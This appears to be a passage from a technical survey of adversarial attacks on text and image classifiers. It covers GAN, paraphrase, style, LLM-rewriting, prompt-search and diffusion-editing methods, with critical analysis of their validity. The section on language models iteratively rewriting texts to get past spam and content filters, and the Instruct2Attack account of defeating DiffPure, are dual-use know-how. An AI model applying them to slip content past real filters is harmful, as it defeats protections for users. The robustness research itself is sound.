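Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, use the same method on images and text. They start with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The *generator* G turns a vector z of random numbers into an image or sentence, and a critic learns to distinguish G's output from real data. After training, nearby vectors usually produce similar outputs. To find the vector for an existing input x, they train a third network, the *inverter* I, penalizing differences between G(I(x)) and x and between I(G(z)) and z.

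The attacker then looks for

x* = G(z*), where z* = arg min ‖z − I(x)‖, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The attacker looks for a vector whose output gets a different label and that is as close as possible to the original's vector. The search needs only the classifier's labels, so it works even on classifiers that have no gradient, such as a random forest (a vote among decision trees).

The simpler of two search procedures draws N random vectors within 0.01 of I(x), generates an output from each and queries the victim model. If no label changes, the attacker draws N vectors at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and keeps moving outward until a label changes. N is 5,000 for images and 100 for text. The other procedure starts with a wide radius and shrinks it whenever it finds a closer adversarial input. Zhao and colleagues report that the second procedure is about four times as fast as the first,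 with similar results.

They used the faster search to compare victim models on 100 images of handwritten digits and 1,260 entailment sentences. The last column shows how often each model required the largest change of any model on the same input.

| Task | Victim model | Accuracy | Average distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| Digits | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
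| Entailment | Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

More accurate models took larger changes to fool, and this pattern held across another 80 digit classifiers. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose using distance to compare classifiers without labelled data.

The distances also indicate how many queries the method needs. To reach a distance of 1.61, the simple search needs 161 rings of 5,000 queries, or 805,000 queries for one digit. The TreeLSTM's average distance of 0.26 means 2,600 queries per sentence. Even a quarter of these numbers is far more than the budgets of 50 or 100 queries in the previous section.

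In the digit experiments, the search changed the strokes instead of adding noise. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a "5" made LeNet classify it as a "3". Zhao and colleagues also attacked a weak classifier, 71.3% accurate, that separates photographs of churches from those of towers. Some edits sharpened a roof or narrowed a building. Another turned a tree into a tower, which could well change the correct label.

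For entailment, they rewrote only the hypothesis. One premise describes a man grilling, and the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" contradicts it. Changing this to "The person is walking a dog" made the LSTM wrongly answer entailment. They also attacked Google Translate, replacing the label with a yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether a verb had disappeared. The German translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" omitted "eating".

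The attack also requires training a generator. Zhao and colleagues used 60,000 digit images, 126,227 photographs each of churches and towers (reduced to 64 × 64 pixels), and sentences of up to ten words from the 570,000 sentence pairs of SNLI. They don't report training times, but they describe GAN training as brittle and had to balance the sizes of the three networks carefully to keep it from collapsing. One generator can serve many inputs and victim models, but a new kind of text requires a new generator.

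That can be a serious obstacle. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, tried to retrain the system for comparison and got a usable generator on only one of three datasets. AG News was one of the failures despite its 128,000 training texts, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the failure. Its texts average 38 words, nearly four times the limit Zhao and colleagues set.

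### When the new label is correct

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples has the premise "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods". The correct label is neutral, since the man may know his way. The search changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and the TreeLSTM's prediction changed to contradiction. The new prediction is correct, because a man walking among trees is not in a bed.

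That change is easy to spot, but a more fluent rewrite can hide the same problem. Suppose an attacker changes the hypothesis to "The man is wandering through the woods". The scene is the same, so a sentence encoder would probably give the rewrite a high similarity score. But the rewrite drops the claim that the man is lost, and the rest follows from the premise, so the correct label is now entailment. A classifier that changes its answer from neutral to entailment is correct, yet the attack is counted as a success. "The man can't find his way out of the woods" would have kept the claim, and labelling that sentence as entailment would be a real error.

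Searching for rewrites that change the classifier's label favors those that also change the text's meaning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewritten film reviews reverse the original opinion, and a sentiment classifier is right 95% of the time on both reversed and faithful rewrites. It correctly changes its label on 95 of the reversed reviews and wrongly changes it on 45 of the 900 faithful ones. Only 45 of the 140 apparent successes, or 32%, are valid. With a classifier that is right 99% of the time, only 9 of 108 are valid, or 8%.

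This complicates the link between distance and accuracy. A perfect classifier would change its answer only when the correct answer changed, so its distance would measure how far the attacker must go to alter the meaning. A small pilot study by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this. People judged 81% of the rewrites that fooled the LSTM to be similar to the originals, but only 58% of those that fooled the more accurate TreeLSTM.

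### Rules, syntax and style

Three later methods avoid training a GAN, and labels alone are enough for all of them.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, object that closeness in a hidden space doesn't guarantee equal meaning. They produce paraphrases by translating a sentence into French and Portuguese and back, and score each one by

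S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)),

where P(x′|x) is the probability of getting x′ from x by this route. The division is necessary because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them, which would make each look worse than the only good paraphrase of another sentence. If P(x′|x) is 0.002 and P(x|x) is 0.1, the score is 0.02, well above the threshold of 0.0008 that Ribeiro and colleagues derived from crowdworkers' judgments. The attacker queries the paraphrases until one changes the label or the score falls below the threshold.

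They then turn individual successes into search-and-replace rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" alters an answer, candidate rules include "What" to "Which" and the narrower "What" plus a noun to "Which" plus that noun. The wider rule also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", so a filter removes it and every other rule that seems to preserve meaning less than 90% of the time. A greedy procedure then picks the set of remaining rules that changes the most predictions.

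On a film-review classifier, replacing "is" with "was" reversed 4% of the correct predictions, and replacing "movie" with "film" reversed 2%. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing to write rules for this classifier. Their rules took an average of 12.9 minutes to write and reversed 3.3% of correct predictions. The same people took 5.4 minutes to review the automatic rules, and the ones they accepted reversed 10.9%. Finding a rule takes many queries, but it can then be applied to new texts without any more.

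Most of these rules change only a word or two. When people rewrote reviews by hand in a separate test, their successful versions differed from the originals by 43 characters on average, compared with 9 for the automatic paraphrases. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the difference to translation systems' tendency to keep a sentence's structure.

Iyyer and colleagues deliberately change a sentence's structure. Their network takes a sentence and a template, which is the top two levels of a grammatical parse tree, and writes a paraphrase in that form. They trained it on more than 50 million English sentence pairs, made by translating the Czech side of a Czech-English collection into English. The attacker generates paraphrases from ten templates, filters out poor ones by word overlap and similarity, and queries the victim with the rest. The attacker uses the victim's labels only to check which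 paraphrases worked.

At least one paraphrase changed a correct prediction for 41.8% of film-review sentences, while ordinary back-translation did so for 20.2%. On SICK, an entailment dataset, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%. Crowdworkers gave the original label to 77.1% of the altered review sentences and 77.7% of the altered SICK pairs.

Qi and colleagues instead change a sentence's style, rewriting it in the manner of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. Their attack queries the classifier with each version. If several versions change the label, the attack keeps the one that a sentence encoder scores as closest to the original. If none does, it generates new versions until it reaches a limit of 50 queries. In one example, a review calls a documentary-like film "an eye-opener". A BERT-type classifier still labels four of the rewrites positive, but it labels as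 negative the tweet version, which starts "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea".

They compared the three generators on BERT with film-review sentences from SST-2 and had people check 200 successful texts from each attack. The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes that the check is representative of attacks on BERT.

| Attack | Success rate | Same sentiment according to people | Estimated valid success |
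|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 26.4% | 3% | 1% |
| Iyyer and colleagues | 52.8% | 43% | 23% |
| Qi and colleagues | 91.5% | 49.5% | 45% |

About half of the best attack's successes are therefore invalid. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) likewise suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's correct label. The 43% for syntactic paraphrases is well below the 77.1% in Iyyer and colleagues' test. Qi and colleagues attacked more accurate models and allowed more attempts per sentence. Either difference could increase the share of successes that come from changed meaning.

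### Rewriting by language models

Unlike these systems, a large language model can learn from failed attempts while rewriting a sentence, because the attacker can put earlier versions and their labels into its next prompt. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid et al., 2025) tests this with labels alone. One model writes a new version, the victim model labels it, and a language model rates how similar it is to the original. The first model then gets both results and tries again, for up to eight rounds of feedback. The attack succeeds only if the label is wrong and the similarity rating is high enough.

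For the invented film review from the earlier sections, the first rewrite might be "This drama about grief is charming and often funny", which the classifier still labels positive. Told that the label hasn't changed, the writer might try understatement, such as "For a drama about grief, it is surprisingly hard to sit through without laughing." Suppose the classifier labels this negative because of "grief" and "hard to sit through". Synonym swaps alone could not produce this sentence. But it also omits the praise for the acting, and a reader could take the laughter as mockery, so the similarity check matters much more than it does in a synonym attack.

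A more elaborate version adds one model that generates a possible explanation for the victim model's label and another that turns this explanation into instructions for the writer. Sultana and colleagues tested both versions on five datasets for content-filtering tasks such as spam detection, and attacked only texts that the victim model had classified correctly.

| Rewriting model | Victim model | Version | Success across datasets | Cost per text |
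|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Simple | 25% to 92% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Elaborate | 47% to 97% | $0.070 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Elaborate | 48% to 93% | not given |

Only the last row fits the hard-label setting well. In the other two, the attacker uses the same model as the victim, so it may get explanations that an outsider could not. The success rates in the last row are in a similar range, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on this advantage. Both Llama 3 and GPT-4o are old by 2026.

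Eight rounds require about ten queries to the victim model, compared with 100 for LimeAttack and PivotAttack. But the attacker must also call other language models. At the listed prices, these calls cost $15 per 1,000 texts with the simple version and $70 with the elaborate one.

The similarity rating is a weak point. When Llama 3 70B handled every step, the simple version beat the elaborate one on both spam datasets. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that many of the simple version's texts were short fragments of the originals, which Llama had still rated as highly similar. They recommend GPT-4o for the rating, but a success rate that depends on which model does the rating can't be taken at face value.

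In other recent rewriting attacks, the attacker sees more than a label. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models paraphrase statements to change a lie-detection classifier's prediction, and they see the classifier's confidence after each attempt. *SPARTA* (2025) searches the hidden space of a text autoencoder, a network that compresses sentences and reconstructs them. It attacks a system that outlines objects in images from written requests, using a score for the outline's accuracy as feedback.

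None of these three studies tests sentiment or entailment, so their results can't be compared directly with those for synonym attacks. A direct comparison would require running the labels-only loop on MR and SNLI against the same BERT model that LBA attacked, with 50 queries per text, and having people label every successful adversarial text from both attacks.

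## Searching for image descriptions that cause misclassification

Zhu and colleagues' attack searches over the wording of the prompt used to generate pictures of animals, although the victim model receives only the pictures. The search can range freely because, unlike a rewritten review, a generated picture has no original whose meaning it must keep.

### Filling the slots in a prompt

All the animal prompts follow one template with seven slots: the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the angle of view. The animal's name stays fixed because it supplies the correct label. The weather slot has eight options: sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy and humid. If every slot had eight options, the template would allow 8⁷ prompts, or about 2.1 million. For a new task, such as vehicles, GPT-4 can write the word lists, using the animal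 lists as an example.

The attacker fills the slots at random to make 20 prompts. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, draws eight pictures from each prompt, and the victim model labels every picture. The fitness of a prompt p is

F(p) = ASR(p) + 0.1 × SEM(p).

ASR(p) is the share of images generated from prompt p that the victim model misclassifies. SEM(p) is the CLIP similarity between those images and a plain phrase such as "a photo of a cat".

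Drawing several pictures per prompt gets round the step function that makes hard-label attacks on text so difficult. The generator draws a different picture each time, so the share of wrong labels can rise gradually, in steps of 0.125. These two prompts and their scores are invented:

| Prompt | Errors | CLIP similarity | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two green cats in clothes, stretching on a foggy day | 5 of 8 | 0.24 | 0.649 |
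| One white cat in a hat, sitting on a rainy day | 2 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.278 |

The search is a genetic algorithm, like HLGA's search on text. A prompt's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, so the first prompt is 2.3 times as likely to be chosen as the second. A child of these two might describe two white cats in clothes, sitting on a foggy day. Each slot then has a 1% chance of changing to another word of the same type. A second draw, with probabilities again proportional to fitness, determines which children survive. The search stops after eight generations, or earlier if the error rate reaches a set threshold. It needs no gradients from the generator or the classifier, so both can be commercial services.

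With 20 prompts of seven slots each, a 1% chance of mutation per slot gives an average of 1.4 mutations per generation. The search therefore mostly recombines the words in the first 20 prompts, though a given weather word has only a 7% chance of being absent from all 20.

### Shrinking the word list

In each generation, the attacker also takes the prompt with the lowest fitness, picks two of its words at random and deletes them from the word lists. Words in the worst prompt are more likely to be useless, but this rule can also delete useful ones. If "foggy" is in that prompt, for example, it has a two in seven chance of deletion.

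Zhu and colleagues report that this step reduced queries from 201 to 127 (37%) in searches that stopped once the error rate passed 70%. They don't define a query, but they relate the number to the price and usage limits of image generators, so they are evidently counting requests to the generator, not labels from the victim model.

A query is probably one prompt with its eight pictures, in which case 127 queries produce 1,016 pictures for the victim model to label. It might instead be a batch of four pictures, the number each prompt gives in several of their other experiments, which would make 508. It can't be a single picture, because the first generation alone needs 160. If each label counts as one query, as in the text attacks, the shorter search took roughly 500 to 1,000 queries and the longer one 800 to 1,600. At the price Zhu and colleagues quote for DALL·E 3, $0.12 per picture, 1,016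 pictures would cost about $122. The search produces a set of prompts that can each generate any number of new pictures, whereas a text attack uses all its queries on one input.

It is unclear why deleting words would save so much. If deleting a word only keeps it out of later mutations, the deletion affects about 1.4 choices per generation. Either the attacker also removes the word from existing prompts, which isn't in the published description, or much of the difference between 201 and 127 is luck.

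### Error rates on ten animals

The main experiment used ten animals, 20 final prompts per animal and eight pictures per prompt, for a total of 1,600 pictures. The victim models were two versions of ResNet101, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained further on Animals-10. The table shows the average share of pictures that each version misclassified.

| Prompts | Trained on ImageNet | Trained further on Animals-10 |
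|---|---|---|
| Plain ("an image of a dog") | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic search | 84.7% | 85.7% |

The template accounts for a good part of the effect, since filling it with random words raises the error rate from 4.1% to 36.5%. The gain from searching varies by animal. On the ImageNet version, searching raised the error rate for dogs from 76.5% to 89.4%, and for chickens from 3.0% to 77.2%.

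*Combinatorial testing* chooses prompts so that every combination of a few slots appears at least once. It is a weak baseline here because it is designed for coverage. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) uses it to try many combinations, then ranks them and keeps the worst. Zhu and colleagues instead average over all the prompts it produces, so the 37.6% measures how common errors are across the template, not how bad the worst prompts are.

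A fairer control would draw as many random prompts as the genetic search tries and keep the 20 with the highest measured error rates. Both sets of prompts would then need to be tested on new pictures, because eight pictures per prompt give a noisy estimate. If 160 prompts all had a true error rate of 36.5%, the top 20 would average about 66% by luck, but new pictures from the same prompts would average about 36.5%. If the 84.7% comes from the pictures that guided the search, it is too high for the same reason.

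Luck can't explain most of the result, though. Prompts with a true error rate of 3%, like the random ones for chickens, would almost never produce six errors out of eight. Zhu and colleagues also report stable results when they generated new pictures from their prompts, and the tests with other generators, described below, also had to use new pictures.

### How a small CLIP term could matter

To test the CLIP term, Zhu and colleagues ran the search with and without it, again stopping when the error rate passed 70%. Ten volunteers then rated, from 1 to 10, how much of the target animal appeared in 50 misclassified pictures from each version. The average was 8.1 with the term and 3.3 without it. The lower score suggests that many of the pictures made without the term hardly showed the animal, in which case the classifier was not wrong about them.

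The size of this effect is hard to reconcile with the formula. One more error in eight pictures adds 0.125 to the fitness, while a rise in CLIP similarity from 0 to 1 adds only 0.1. The CLIP term can therefore do little more than separate prompts with equal error rates, and it separates them only weakly. For example, two prompts with six errors each and similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 have fitness scores of 0.78 and 0.77, so the first is 1.3% more likely to be chosen. Even if that advantage compounded over both draws in all eight generations, it would only reach about 23%.

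The CLIP term matters more when most prompts cause no errors. Suppose four of 20 prompts cause one error each, the rest cause none, and every similarity is 0.25. Without the term, all the parents come from those four prompts, which may be the ones whose pictures barely show the animal. With it, 40% of the parents come from the other 16. The term could help considerably for chickens, but much less for dogs or sheep, where random prompts already cause errors more than half the time.

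The program may also have used a different scale from the printed formula. Many CLIP classifiers multiply the cosine by 100 before turning it into probabilities, as Metzen and colleagues do. On that scale, a difference of 0.1 in similarity would add 1 to the fitness, as much as misclassifying all eight pictures, and the similarity term would dominate the search. Zhu and colleagues have published their code, so this is easy to check. The ratings may also come from only a few searches, in which case a single search that drifted towards pictures without animals could have lowered the average a lot.

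### Other generators and classifiers

Zhu and colleagues took 50 prompts found with Midjourney and 50 found with Stable Diffusion, an open-source generator, and ran them through seven image generators. The table shows the share of the resulting pictures that ResNet101 misclassified.

| Generator that drew the pictures | Prompts found with Midjourney | Prompts found with Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
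| Midjourney | 93% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion | 73% | 73% |
| DALL·E 2 | 78% | 58% |
| DALL·E 3 | 63% | 53% |
| Mysterious XL | 80% | 60% |
| Dreamshaper XL | 90% | 80% |
| Real Cartoon XL | 80% | 80% |

The prompts clearly don't depend on the quirks of one generator. But there are no figures for plain or random prompts on the other generators, so it is hard to say how much of each error rate comes from the prompt's wording. A classifier trained on photographs may do badly on images from Real Cartoon XL whatever the prompt.

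Pictures made against one classifier also fooled others. Of 100 pictures made against a ResNet, between 86 and 92 fooled each of eleven other classifiers. These included versions of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L trained to resist adversarial noise, which misclassified 88 and 91 of the pictures, respectively. That training concentrates on small pixel changes, so it is not surprising that it does little against fog or clothing.

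ConvNeXt-L misclassified 77 of the 100 pictures from a search against it, but nine of the eleven other classifiers misclassified more. If the search had found weaknesses peculiar to ConvNeXt-L, that model should have made the most errors. The pictures are probably hard for any classifier, perhaps because fog and clothes hide the animal, and some may not show the animal at all.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026), Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues repeated the method with Z-Image, a newer open-source generator, keeping the 20 starting prompts and eight generations. Their prompts had an error rate above 84%. They then tested the pictures on *vision-language models*, which learn from images paired with text. CLIP, which chooses the label whose description best matches a picture, classified only 38.25% correctly. SigLIP2, a newer model that works similarly, was more robust in nearly all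 of their tests. Some models for outlining objects and answering questions about pictures also did worse on these images.

CLIP's low accuracy is odd, because the fitness formula rewards pictures that match the correct description according to CLIP. Besides the term's small weight, the likely reason is that SEM ignores the other labels. A picture with a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of a cat" scores well, but CLIP will classify it as a dog if "a photo of a dog" scores 0.26. Subtracting the highest score among the wrong labels would fix this, but it would also rule out pictures that fool CLIP for the same reasons as the victim model.

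### Which words cause the errors

Because every picture comes from a known prompt, the tester can look for words shared by the prompts that cause misclassification. Zhu and colleagues examined 198 misclassified pictures from prompts with very high error rates. "Green" appeared in the prompts for 61.0% of the pictures, "stretching" for 53.3%, "two" for 50.5%, "foggy" for 46.3% and "humid" for 35.5%. "Foggy" and "humid" are two of eight weather words, each of which would appear 12.5% of the time if all were equally common.

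These frequencies don't prove that each word causes errors. With seven or eight errors per prompt, 198 pictures could come from fewer than 30 prompts, and many of those may descend from the same parents. In a genetic search, a useless word can spread because it shares a prompt with a useful one. For example, "green" might be frequent because it appeared in prompts with "foggy".

A follow-up test used the frequent words in 12 new prompts, such as one for a dog wearing clothes on a foggy day. ResNet101 misclassified 72.9% of the 48 pictures, compared with 29.3% for random words. This confirms that the words increase misclassification as a group, but measuring the effect of each word would require changing one slot in the prompt at a time.

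The same words also worked against a classifier that labels faces by race. Its label differed from the race named in the prompt for 53.3% of 120 pictures, compared with 25.0% for random words, and a full genetic search raised the rate to 89%. The correct label is less certain here, because viewers may not agree on a person's race from a picture.

Zhu and colleagues also printed some of the animal pictures and photographed the prints, and they report that ResNet101 still misclassified the photographs. To test whether the words also lead to errors on photographs of real animals, they collected 50 pictures from Google with searches such as "A cat is stretching", and another 50 with random words from the template. ResNet101 misclassified 21 pictures in the first group (42%) and seven in the second (14%). The difference of 28 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 45.

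That interval treats the pictures as independent, but results from the same search often look alike, so the real uncertainty is larger. The comparison also depends on both groups having a similar mix of animals, since error rates on random prompts ranged from 3.0% for chickens to 76.5% for dogs. Even so, the comparison is the best evidence that the search found something about the classifier and not just about generated pictures. It provides little evidence about the most frequent word, because photographs of green cats are rare.

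### Starting from failures instead of a template

A template can only reveal problems its designer thought to include. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, avoid this by using a captioning model to describe the failures. They generate many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and collect the ones the classifier gets wrong. The captioning model describes these pictures, and the generator makes new ones from the descriptions. If a description produces a higher error rate than the plain prompt, they shorten it to find the part responsible.

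They tried this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows how often it gave one particular wrong label.

| Correct label | Wrong label | Words added | Plain prompt | With added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | Bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | Chainlink fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

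The flower makes the mistake about 500 times as common, which suggests that the classifier has learned to associate flowers with bees, but the classifier still makes it less than 1% of the time. These rates are much lower than those of Zhu and colleagues because the prompts ask for realistic photographs with one added detail, the table counts a single wrong label, and a picture counts as a failure only if the correct label is missing from the classifier's top three. The top-three rule also requires slightly more information than the hard-label setting allows, though a further test on 36 pairs of labels used only the top label.

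Measuring such rare errors can take millions of pictures. Wiles and colleagues generated pictures until they had 20 errors of the chosen kind, which took 9.1 million pictures for the plain Persian cat prompt. The search can also miss descriptions that cause the error more often. Putting the cat in snow, which the automatic method did not suggest, made the snow leopard error five times as common as it was with the green background.

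Wiles and colleagues first checked real photographs using 30 pictures from Google for each search. Flies labelled as bees rose from zero to two when the search added a flower, and crayfish labelled as fences rose from zero to four when it added a net. With so few pictures, either change could be due to chance. They later tested the 36 pairs on up to 100 photographs per search, averaging over five ResNet-50s. The error rate rose for six pairs, including robins labelled as hummingbirds, which went from 1.1% to 10.3% when the robin was flying. For the other 30 pairs, the specific error never occurred with either search. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to the small number of photographs. That is plausible for errors this rare, but most of the discoveries remain unconfirmed outside generated pictures.

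Metzen and colleagues' PromptAttack uses a template like that of Zhu and colleagues but covers its combinations systematically. For minivans, it tested 1,230 of 18,720 combinations of viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, with 16 pictures each. It ranks the combinations by the classifier's probabilities, so it is score-based. One of the worst was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer classified 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows. Changing only one of these details did not cause misclassification, so testing colour, weather and viewpoint separately would have missed the problem.

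VGG16 called 25% of the generated minivan pictures snowplows, while ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. Since ConvNeXt-B recognised nearly all the minivans, VGG16's errors can't be due to the generator drawing snowplows by mistake. The animal pictures of Zhu and colleagues can't be checked this way, because they fooled every classifier at a high rate. When Metzen and colleagues found 16 real photographs that fitted the minivan description, ConvNeXt-B called six of them snowplows and VGG16 eight. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but ConvNeXt-B's 1% error rate on generated pictures was evidently a poor guide to its performance on real ones.

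More recent work uses feedback to revise descriptions or questions. *UNBOX* (2026) repeatedly rewrites a prompt to maximize the generated picture's score for a chosen class. The final prompt describes what the classifier associates with that class, which can expose a false association like the one between bees and flowers. However, the method needs the class score. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a model to generate image questions that a vision-language model answers wrongly. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. *FailureAtlas* (2025) searches for failures in the text-to-image models, whose mistakes can otherwise look like classifier errors.

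### Weakness or attack

These methods find prompts that produce misclassified images, so none of them can make a classifier mislabel a particular existing photograph. They can help an attacker who can use any picture of a horse, because the attacker can generate pictures until one gets past the filter. Each such picture is an unrestricted adversarial example in the sense of Song and colleagues, provided that people still see a horse.

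The description is usually the more useful result for a tester, and is better called a discovered weakness than an attack. Showing that the weakness exists requires evidence of how often the classifier fails on that kind of picture, so one misclassified picture isn't enough. The tester needs to generate new pictures after the search and compare their error rate with that of a plain prompt. If the classifier gets eight out of eight new pictures wrong, the true error rate is probably at least 69%, using the same 95% bound as the PivotAttack example. The weakness matters outside the generator only if the description also raises the error rate on real photographs, as "flying" did for robins.

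## Editing a given image with language

An attacker who needs the victim model to mislabel one particular photograph has to edit that photograph and leave its correct label alone.

The simplest such edits change only the colours. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method by Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), who represented each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness, then shifted the hue and saturation at random. If every pixel shifts by the same amount, a red car may turn green, but its edges and shading stay the same and people still see a car.

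This attack needs only the victim model's predicted labels. The attacker tries random colour shifts, querying the model after each one, until the label changes. If each shift had an independent 2% chance of changing the label, the attack would succeed within 100 queries 87% of the time. However, the method cannot add snow or change a background, and a colour shift can make the original label wrong, for example by making an orange look like a lemon.

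### How an editor combines a photograph and an instruction

A diffusion editor can make much richer changes. InstructPix2Pix (2023) edits a photograph to follow an instruction such as "make it in snow". Like other latent diffusion models, it works on a compressed version of the picture, which has 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608 for a photograph of 256 × 256 pixels.

At each denoising step the editor's network makes three predictions: e₀ without any input, e₁ with the photograph, and e₂ with both the photograph and the instruction. The editor combines them as

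e = e₀ + s_I(e₁ − e₀) + s_T(e₂ − e₁).

The first difference is the effect of the photograph, and the second is the effect of the instruction. The usual strengths are s_I = 1.5 and s_T = 7.5. A higher s_I keeps the result closer to the photograph, and a higher s_T makes the edit stronger.

An attacker can reword the instruction without changing the editor, which requires only one query per edited picture. The attacker can also change the guidance strengths, the latent vector from which the picture forms, or the partly denoised picture at each step. Adjusting each position separately means setting thousands of numbers, so most attacks use gradients to set them.

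### Making it snow with Instruct2Attack

*Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from HQA-Attack, attacks by changing the guidance strengths. It multiplies the photograph's effect by α and the instruction's effect by β. α and β each contain 4,096 numbers between 0 and 1, one for every position in the compressed picture.

Suppose the editor receives a photograph of a school bus on a summer road and the instruction "make it in snow". With every multiplier at 1, it covers the road and roof with snow, and ResNet-18 still classifies the image as "school bus". If the three predictions at one position are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.34, the combined value is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.70. If the attack lowers α to 0.5 and β to 0.8 at that position, the value falls to 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.49, which slightly changes how the image develops there.

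To choose the multipliers, the attacker maximises

L = C(x′, y) − 100 × max(0, d(x′, x) − 0.3).

C is the victim model's error on the edited picture x′ when the correct label is y. The distance d is *LPIPS*, which compares the features a neural network computes for two pictures and so tracks visible resemblance better than pixel differences do. The second term penalises pictures whose distance from the photograph exceeds 0.3.

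The attacker computes the gradient of L through the victim model, the image decoder and all 20 denoising steps, then moves every multiplier up or down by 0.1. The attacker repeats this up to 200 times, stopping when the label is wrong and the distance is within the limit. In the example, the attack might stop after eight rounds with an image of a snowy bus that ResNet-18 classifies as a snowplow.

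Liu and colleagues ran this instruction on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the victim models' accuracy.

| Victim model | Original | Plain snow edit | Only β adjusted | Only α adjusted | Both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.6% | 64.0% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 71.6% | 30.4% | 25.4% | 2.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.2% | 81.0% | 50.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
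| ConvNeXt-L | 84.0% | 81.4% | 51.6% | 35.4% | 13.4% |
| Swin-B | 81.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 32.6% | 10.0% |
| Swin-L | 82.4% | 82.4% | 54.2% | 36.0% | 8.8% |

Adding snow without the optimisation lowers accuracy by only 0 to 5.8 points. The optimisation causes nearly all the damage, and weakening the photograph's influence contributes more than adjusting the instruction's influence. The choice of instruction also matters little. In the main test, on 5,000 photographs, average accuracy over all the models was between 15.4% and 17.6% for each of five instructions, which included "make it at night" and "make it a vintage photo". For the fifth, GPT-4 used an automatic caption of each photograph to write a separate instruction, such as adding bamboo behind a panda.

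Ordinary snow edits have an average distance of 0.29 from the original image. When Liu and colleagues lowered the distance limit to 0.1, which leaves room for much less snow, the attack still reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.6%. This is further evidence that the snow is often not the reason the model gets these pictures wrong. A tester would therefore be mistaken to conclude from these results that the model fails in snow.

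Looser limits make the attack stronger but reduce image quality. Quality is measured here by *FID*, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures; lower values mean the sets are more similar. FID rose from 34.7 at a limit of 0.1 to 56.7 at 0.3 and 82.3 with no effective limit, while accuracy fell from 15.6% to 2.0% and 0.2%.

### What the comparison with noise shows

In the main test, Instruct2Attack reduced the accuracy of six ordinary classifiers to between 1.2% and 9.3%. It also reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 5.0% on a Swin-L model trained to resist adversarial noise. AutoAttack, a standard set of noise attacks, reduced that model's accuracy to 59.6%.

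This is less of a breakthrough than it seems, because AutoAttack could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. A noise attack with Instruct2Attack's limit of 0.3 on perceptual distance reduced the same Swin-L to 1.4% accuracy. The robust model failed because larger changes were allowed, not because of the language.

Instruct2Attack has a clearer advantage against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. With this defence, Swin-L kept 79.9% accuracy under the perceptual noise attack and 55.2% under Instruct2Attack. In a test on 200 photographs where the attacker took the defence into account, Swin-B kept 62.5% under the noise attack and 20.5% under Instruct2Attack. Purification removes noise, but it can leave snow and altered shapes in place because they look like parts of a normal picture.

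All of these attacks use the victim's gradients. Liu and colleagues got their "black-box" results by transfer, testing images made to fool one model on other models. Ordinary models averaged 57.2% accuracy under their attack and 54.7% under StAdv, which bends the picture locally, so StAdv was slightly stronger. Noise-resistant models averaged 39.9% under their attack and 60.8% under StAdv.

They also report a transfer success rate of 82.58% from Swin-L to ResNet-18, but this is 100% minus the final accuracy of 17.42%, so it includes images that ResNet-18 misclassified before the attack. If the victim was the noise-resistant ResNet-18, which starts at 52.9% accuracy, the attack removed about 67% of the correct answers.

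### LANCE: editing the caption

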